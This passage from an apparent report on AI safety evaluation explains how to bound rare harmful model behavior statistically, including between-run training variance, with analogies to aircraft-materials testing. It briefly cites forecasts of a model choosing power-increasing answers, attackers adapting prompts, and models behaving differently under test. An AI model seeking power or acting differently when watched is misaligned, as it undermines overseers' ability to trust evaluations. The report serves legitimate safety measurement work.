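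The method also worked for behavior that nobody was trying to provoke. The researchers generated 100,000 system prompts (a developer's standing instructions) for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. They forecast the highest probability, across these prompts, that Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose a misaligned answer, such as one that increased its own power. The average absolute error was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. The questions were multiple-choice, and a model's answers to them may not match its actions in a longer task.

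All the forecasts assume that test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution, and that the highest scores continue to follow a straight line beyond the tested range. The largest experiments covered 500,000 prompts, while a popular model may receive billions. The line is fitted to only ten prompts, so a different random test set can change it considerably.

Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecast with prompts from actual use, which would help when use changes gradually. They did not study attackers who adjust their prompts to the model's answers. Such an attacker might find a dangerous prompt within a few hundred attempts, even if random prompting is forecast to take a hundred million attempts to find one.

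## What can be bounded when a model is trained only once

Developers usually train their largest models once. They can test each model as often as they like, but one run provides no evidence of how much other runs would differ. To bound the behavior of models produced by the same training recipe, they have to estimate the between-run variance from other evidence or assume a value for it.

### Why one run gives no estimate

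For $k$ runs with $J$ scores each, the between-run mean square is

$$\frac{J\sum_{i=1}^{k}(\bar x_i-\bar x)^2}{k-1},$$

where $\bar x_i$ is the average of run $i$ and $\bar x$ is the overall average. The denominator is the number of degrees of freedom, meaning how many independent differences between runs the data contain. With one run, the run's average is the overall average, so the numerator and the denominator are both zero. The result is 0/0, which is undefined. It is not an estimate that the variance is zero.

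More scores from the same run don't help separate the recipe's mean $\mu$ from the run effect $b_1$, because each score is $(\mu + b_1) + e_{1j}$ and so contains the same sum of the two. A typical run of a recipe with a mean of 94 would produce the same scores as a run 3 points below the mean of a recipe with a mean of 97.

A second run makes the calculation possible, but the result is barely useful. If two runs average 93.5 and 94.5 on the same prompts, their standard deviation is 0.71 points. The B-basis multiplier for two measurements is 20.6, so the lower limit is 79.4.

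Even a few repeated runs take a lot of computing. Madaan and colleagues trained each of their ten 7-billion-parameter models on 256 A100 processors for 50,000 steps of 4.3 seconds. That is about 15,300 A100-hours per model and 153,000 for all ten. Testing a model on 13 benchmarks took only about 28 processor-hours, so one more training run would use as much computing as repeating all the tests about 550 times. Training compute grows roughly with the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, so a model with ten times as many of each would need about 1.5 million A100-hours for a single run.

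### What materials engineers do with too few batches

Engineers testing a new composite also have few batches, and those batches are often too alike. The standard remedy is to raise the coefficient of variation (CV), which is the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean. Castillo gives the rule:

| Measured CV | CV used in the calculation |
|---|---|
| Below 4% | 6% |
| 4% to 8% | Half the measured value, plus 4% |
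| 8% or more | The measured value |

Suppose 18 specimens have a mean strength of 100 and a standard deviation of 3. The ordinary B-basis value is 100 − 1.974 × 3, or 94.1. The rule doubles the coefficient of variation from 3% to 6%, which lowers the value to 88.2. Castillo separately advises caution whenever a B-basis value is 90% of the mean or more, because the measured variation is then unusually low.

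The adjustment applies only until the manufacturer has tested about 8 to 15 production batches, after which engineers can use the measured CV. Engineers can't use the adjustment to hide a known problem, because it does not apply if the batches fail the test for pooling. The alternative is analysis of variance, whose results Castillo labels "estimates" when there are fewer than five batches.

With only one or two batches, Castillo sometimes calculates an estimate using a CV of at least 8%. Another method uses the CV from a larger dataset. Engineers with few specimens of a laminate (a stack of layers) can use the CV from a larger set of lamina (single-layer) specimens, provided that laminates vary no more than laminas do. If the smaller dataset has the larger CV, they use that instead. With five laminate and 27 lamina specimens, the B-basis multiplier is 2.163, compared with 3.407 for five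 specimens alone. The organization behind CMH-17 has approved neither method, so these results are also only estimates.

### Reruns with a new seed and real retraining

Five models that a developer trains in one month, changing only the seed, are the right sample for a claim about that exact training recipe. But when a company retrains a model a year later, it will probably have new data, new code and partly different staff, so the five models may not represent the new one.

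Kirouane and Petrocheilos describe the spread between seeds as "the distribution of results produced by doing nothing at all", so it is a good baseline for judging whether a change had an effect. It is closer to a minimum when predicting how much a retrained model will differ, because deliberate changes add their own variation.

In the experiment by Chang and colleagues, the data recipe accounted for 49% of the variance in the models' average non-refusal rates, so the standard deviation across models with different data was about 1.4 times what it would be across reruns on fixed data. The interval for the 49% puts this ratio between 1.1 and 1.8. The ratio is only a rough guide for other models. A company's successive datasets may differ less than those 25 recipes did, but the company might also change the architecture and the post-training method, which the experiment kept fixed.

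Tomblin, Ng and Raju (2001), in *Material Qualification and Equivalency for Polymer Matrix Composite Material Systems*, warn that aircraft manufacturers may have to repeat some or all of the tests, rather than rely on old results, after a change to the material, process, tooling or facility.

### Borrowing the variance from smaller models

A developer can train a small model several times and assume that the large model varies no more. *ReScraper* (2026), a study of methods for cleaning web data, trained its smallest model, with 400 million parameters, using five seeds on each of two datasets. It measured seed variance only at this size, "following common practice". The worst run on one dataset scored higher than the best run on the other, which is strong evidence of a difference at that size. For the larger models, the same conclusion depends partly on the assumption that their results vary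 no more between seeds.

Suppose one large model refuses 94% of a fixed set of harmful prompts, and the refusal rate across repeated training runs of small models has a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If the developer treats 1.5 as the large model's known standard deviation, the B-basis multiplier for one run is 1.282 + 1.645 = 2.93, and the limit for a new run's average refusal rate is 94 − 2.93 × 1.5 = 89.6. If the large model's true standard deviation were 3 points, limits calculated this way would be too high 43% of the time instead of 5%.

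So it matters whether the variance shrinks as models grow, and for prediction error it often seems to. *BERTology of Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) trained models of several sizes on chemical structures, with five seeds each. The 95% margin of error for the average training loss fell from 0.0090 for the smallest model to 0.0006 for the largest. On held-out data, the loss itself also fell, so the margin as a share of the loss fell only from 1.1% to 0.8%.

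The evidence on behavior and test scores points in both directions:

| Measure | Smaller models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Programming problems solved after reinforcement learning (*Correctness vs Efficiency*) | 7 billion parameters: standard deviation of 0.7 to 1 point | 32 billion: below 0.5 points |
| Drop in the correlation between models' jailbreak failures after a new pretraining run (Chang and colleagues) | 150 million: 0.204 | 1 billion: 0.171 |
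| Accuracy after fine-tuning BERT (Jordan) | Standard deviation of 0.21 points | 2.08 points |
| Pretraining runs with unusually low accuracy (*PolyPythias*) | 14 to 160 million: none of 40 | 410 million: 2 of 10 |
| Use of the correct grammatical rule (Zhao and colleagues) | 3 layers: scores around 70% | 6 layers: mostly 100%, some 0% |

The *PolyPythias* result could be luck, but if bad runs were equally likely at every size, the two bad runs would both be among the ten largest models only about 4% of the time.

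Zhao and colleagues offer the best explanation of why the variance can grow. They trained small models to add numbers, using 200 seeds per size, and tested them on longer numbers than any in the training data. At the smallest size, every run failed. As size increased, some runs began to succeed, and eventually most did. If a share $p$ of runs scores 100% and the rest score 0%, the standard deviation is $100\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ points. It is zero when every run fails, 30 when one run in ten succeeds and 50 when half do. A developer who measured the variance only at the smallest size would wrongly conclude that the seed hardly matters.

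Increasing a model's size can also remove a split between training runs, as it did in the multiple-choice experiment. But the larger model's runs split too when the training data included fewer exam questions. A larger model's runs might therefore agree on the tasks that split smaller models' runs, but split on harder ones.

Agreement between models also depends on what they are predicting. Fehlauer and colleagues found that trained models were less alike on rare words than they had been before training. Average prediction error would not show this, because common words dominate the average.

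Developers also change other settings when they train a larger model. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) reports that the loss of a 50-million-parameter model trained with five seeds had a standard deviation of about 0.0027 at the best settings. The standard deviation was up to three times larger with higher learning rates (larger updates at each step) or smaller batches of training data. The variance between runs can also change irregularly as the amount of data grows, even when a method's performance improves regularly, according to *A Tale of Two Variances* (2026), a study of Bayesian deep learning.

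For prediction error and broad averages, borrowing the variance from other runs seems reasonable, though the limit will probably be somewhat too low. The variance should still come from the same test, because it can differ widely between tests. When Madaan and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models, the average standard deviation between seeds was 0.21 points on HellaSwag, which has about 10,000 questions, and 2.15 on COPA, which has 100. They found that the variance stayed fairly constant as the models improved during training, so their estimates may hold for longer runs.

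The limit could be much too high for a dangerous ability that appears only in large models, or for a safety behavior that some runs fail to learn. Measuring the standard deviation at several model sizes helps. If it falls with size, using the largest value is still more cautious than assuming it keeps falling, much as engineers use the larger of the two CVs for laminates.

### Repeating only part of the training

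Post-training usually takes much less compute than pretraining, so a developer can repeat it several times from one pretrained model. To apply a bound from these runs to the full training recipe, the developer must assume that another pretraining run would have made little difference.

The small spreads in several reinforcement learning experiments give some support for this, but only for test scores. Suppose a developer repeated post-training on one pretrained model often enough to know the tenth percentile of the results exactly. If pretraining contributed 63% of the variance, as it did for the non-refusal rates that Chang and colleagues reported, and the distributions were normal, that percentile would be higher than the full recipe's for about 74% of pretrained models.

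A developer can start the repetition a little earlier. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) took a 1.6-billion-parameter model that had completed 90% of its pretraining and finished it three times with different data. The average test scores were 55.7, 55.5 and 55.6. Individual tests varied more, with one ranging from 63.1 to 64.8. Changing the data at the end of training therefore had little effect on the average in this experiment, but all three models shared the first 90% of training and any chance effects from it.

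Post-training must also be repeated more than a few times to give a stable estimate of the variance between runs. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter model in a new answering style with three seeds. The share of stereotyped answers rose by 1.24, 0.57 and 0.66 percentage points. The largest and smallest increases differed by 0.67 points, which is more than the smallest increase. The study reports the range instead of a single value because three runs are too few for a stable estimate.

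For a claim about the full recipe, this substitute usually errs on the unsafe side because it leaves out the variance from pretraining. A developer could add an allowance for that variance, which would be about 1.7 times the post-training variance if the shares from the 1-billion-parameter models applied, but this again relies on results from small models.

### Assuming a minimum variance

A developer could follow the composites rule and set a minimum between-run variance, assuming that the true variance is no larger. Engineers can defend their minimum because they expect composites to have a coefficient of variation of at least 6%. AI developers have no comparable record, and some of the measures they use vary much more than others. Final HellaSwag scores in Madaan and colleagues' study had a standard deviation of 0.12 points, while a single model's non-refusal rate in Chang and colleagues'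 study typically differed from its recipe's average by 3.44 points.

A percentage of the mean is also a poor way to set a floor on the standard deviation of AI scores, because the result depends on which rate the developer reports. In the earlier refusal example, the mean was 94% and the standard deviation 1.58 points, a CV of 1.7%. The composites rule would raise the standard deviation to 5.6 points. If the developer instead reported the 6% of requests the model did not refuse, the same standard deviation would be a CV of 26%, and the rule would leave it unchanged. A floor in percentage points would at least be the same for both rates.

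When no floor is easy to defend, the developer can calculate the largest variation between runs at which the claim would still hold. Suppose a company requires a lower limit of at least 90% and its only model averages 94%. The between-run standard deviation can then be at most 4/2.93, or about 1.4 points. Readers can compare this figure with the spread in similar models. If the best available figure for that spread were 3.44 points, the company could not defend its claim about the recipe, however well this model did.

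A floor makes the limit too low for measures that vary little between runs. For behaviors that differ sharply between runs, it can still leave the limit far too high, because a standard deviation of 2 or 3 points is too small to account for a run that scores zero. Unlike a borrowed variance, a floor doesn't have to depend on a trend with model size, and developers could lower it as they complete more full training runs.

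### Limiting the claim to the released weights

The last substitute does not need the missing variance, because the developer makes no claim about other runs. It corresponds to the premium selection rule for aircraft materials.

A statistical bound works best for behavior that ordinary tests can trigger. The bound will probably be too high if the test prompts differ from real use, the grader makes mistakes, or the model behaves differently in tests.

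A developer also can't recover the between-run variance from a single model's standard error on these tests, because the two measure different things and their ratio depends on the test. In the results from Madaan and colleagues, the standard deviation between seeds was less than half the standard error on HellaSwag but about 1.6 times the standard error on BIG-Bench Hard.

### Three example claims

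The following claims use invented results. The first is for a released model:

> With 95% confidence, at least 99.9% of single answers to prompts like those users sent in October are acceptable when the released version 1 weights are run with the standard system prompt at a temperature of 1.

The developer drew 2,995 prompts at random from October's conversations and sampled one answer to each, and all the answers were acceptable. The chance of this would be just under 5% if only 99.9% of answers were acceptable, so the developer can claim with 95% confidence that the rate for October's prompts is higher than that. The claim assumes that the grader made no mistakes and that the model did not behave differently in the test. It covers later months only if use stays similar, and it does not cover attackers who search for prompts that produce unacceptable answers.

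The second is for a training recipe that the developer has run once:

> With 95% confidence, at least 90% of full training runs of this recipe would produce final weights that refuse at least 89.6% of the 1,000 prompts in our fixed test set, averaged over ten answers per prompt at a temperature of 1. This bound is an estimate that assumes the runs' average refusal rates follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, the value for smaller models.

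This is the limit calculated earlier from one model that averaged 94%. The data, code and rule for choosing the final checkpoint all stay fixed. The assumed 1.5 points has to include any difference caused by sampling the answers. The normal curve also does not account for a rare bad run.

The third is for a future model, which the company will retrain with new data and code:

> With 95% confidence, at least 90% of models retrained like our last five would, with their final weights, refuse at least 86.2% of the same 1,000 prompts, averaged over ten answers per prompt at a temperature of 1. This estimate assumes that the next retraining is a random draw from the same process as the last five, and that the models' average refusal rates follow a normal distribution.

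The last five models averaged 93%, with a standard deviation of 2 points, so the limit is 93 − 3.407 × 2 = 86.2. These models are a better sample of real retraining than five seeds would be, because the company built them over several years with different data and staff. But they are a poor sample if refusal rates have been rising steadily, if the test prompts have leaked into the training data, or if the next model uses a new kind of post-training. Once the new weights exist, the company can test them to check the result, and that test would support a claim like the first.
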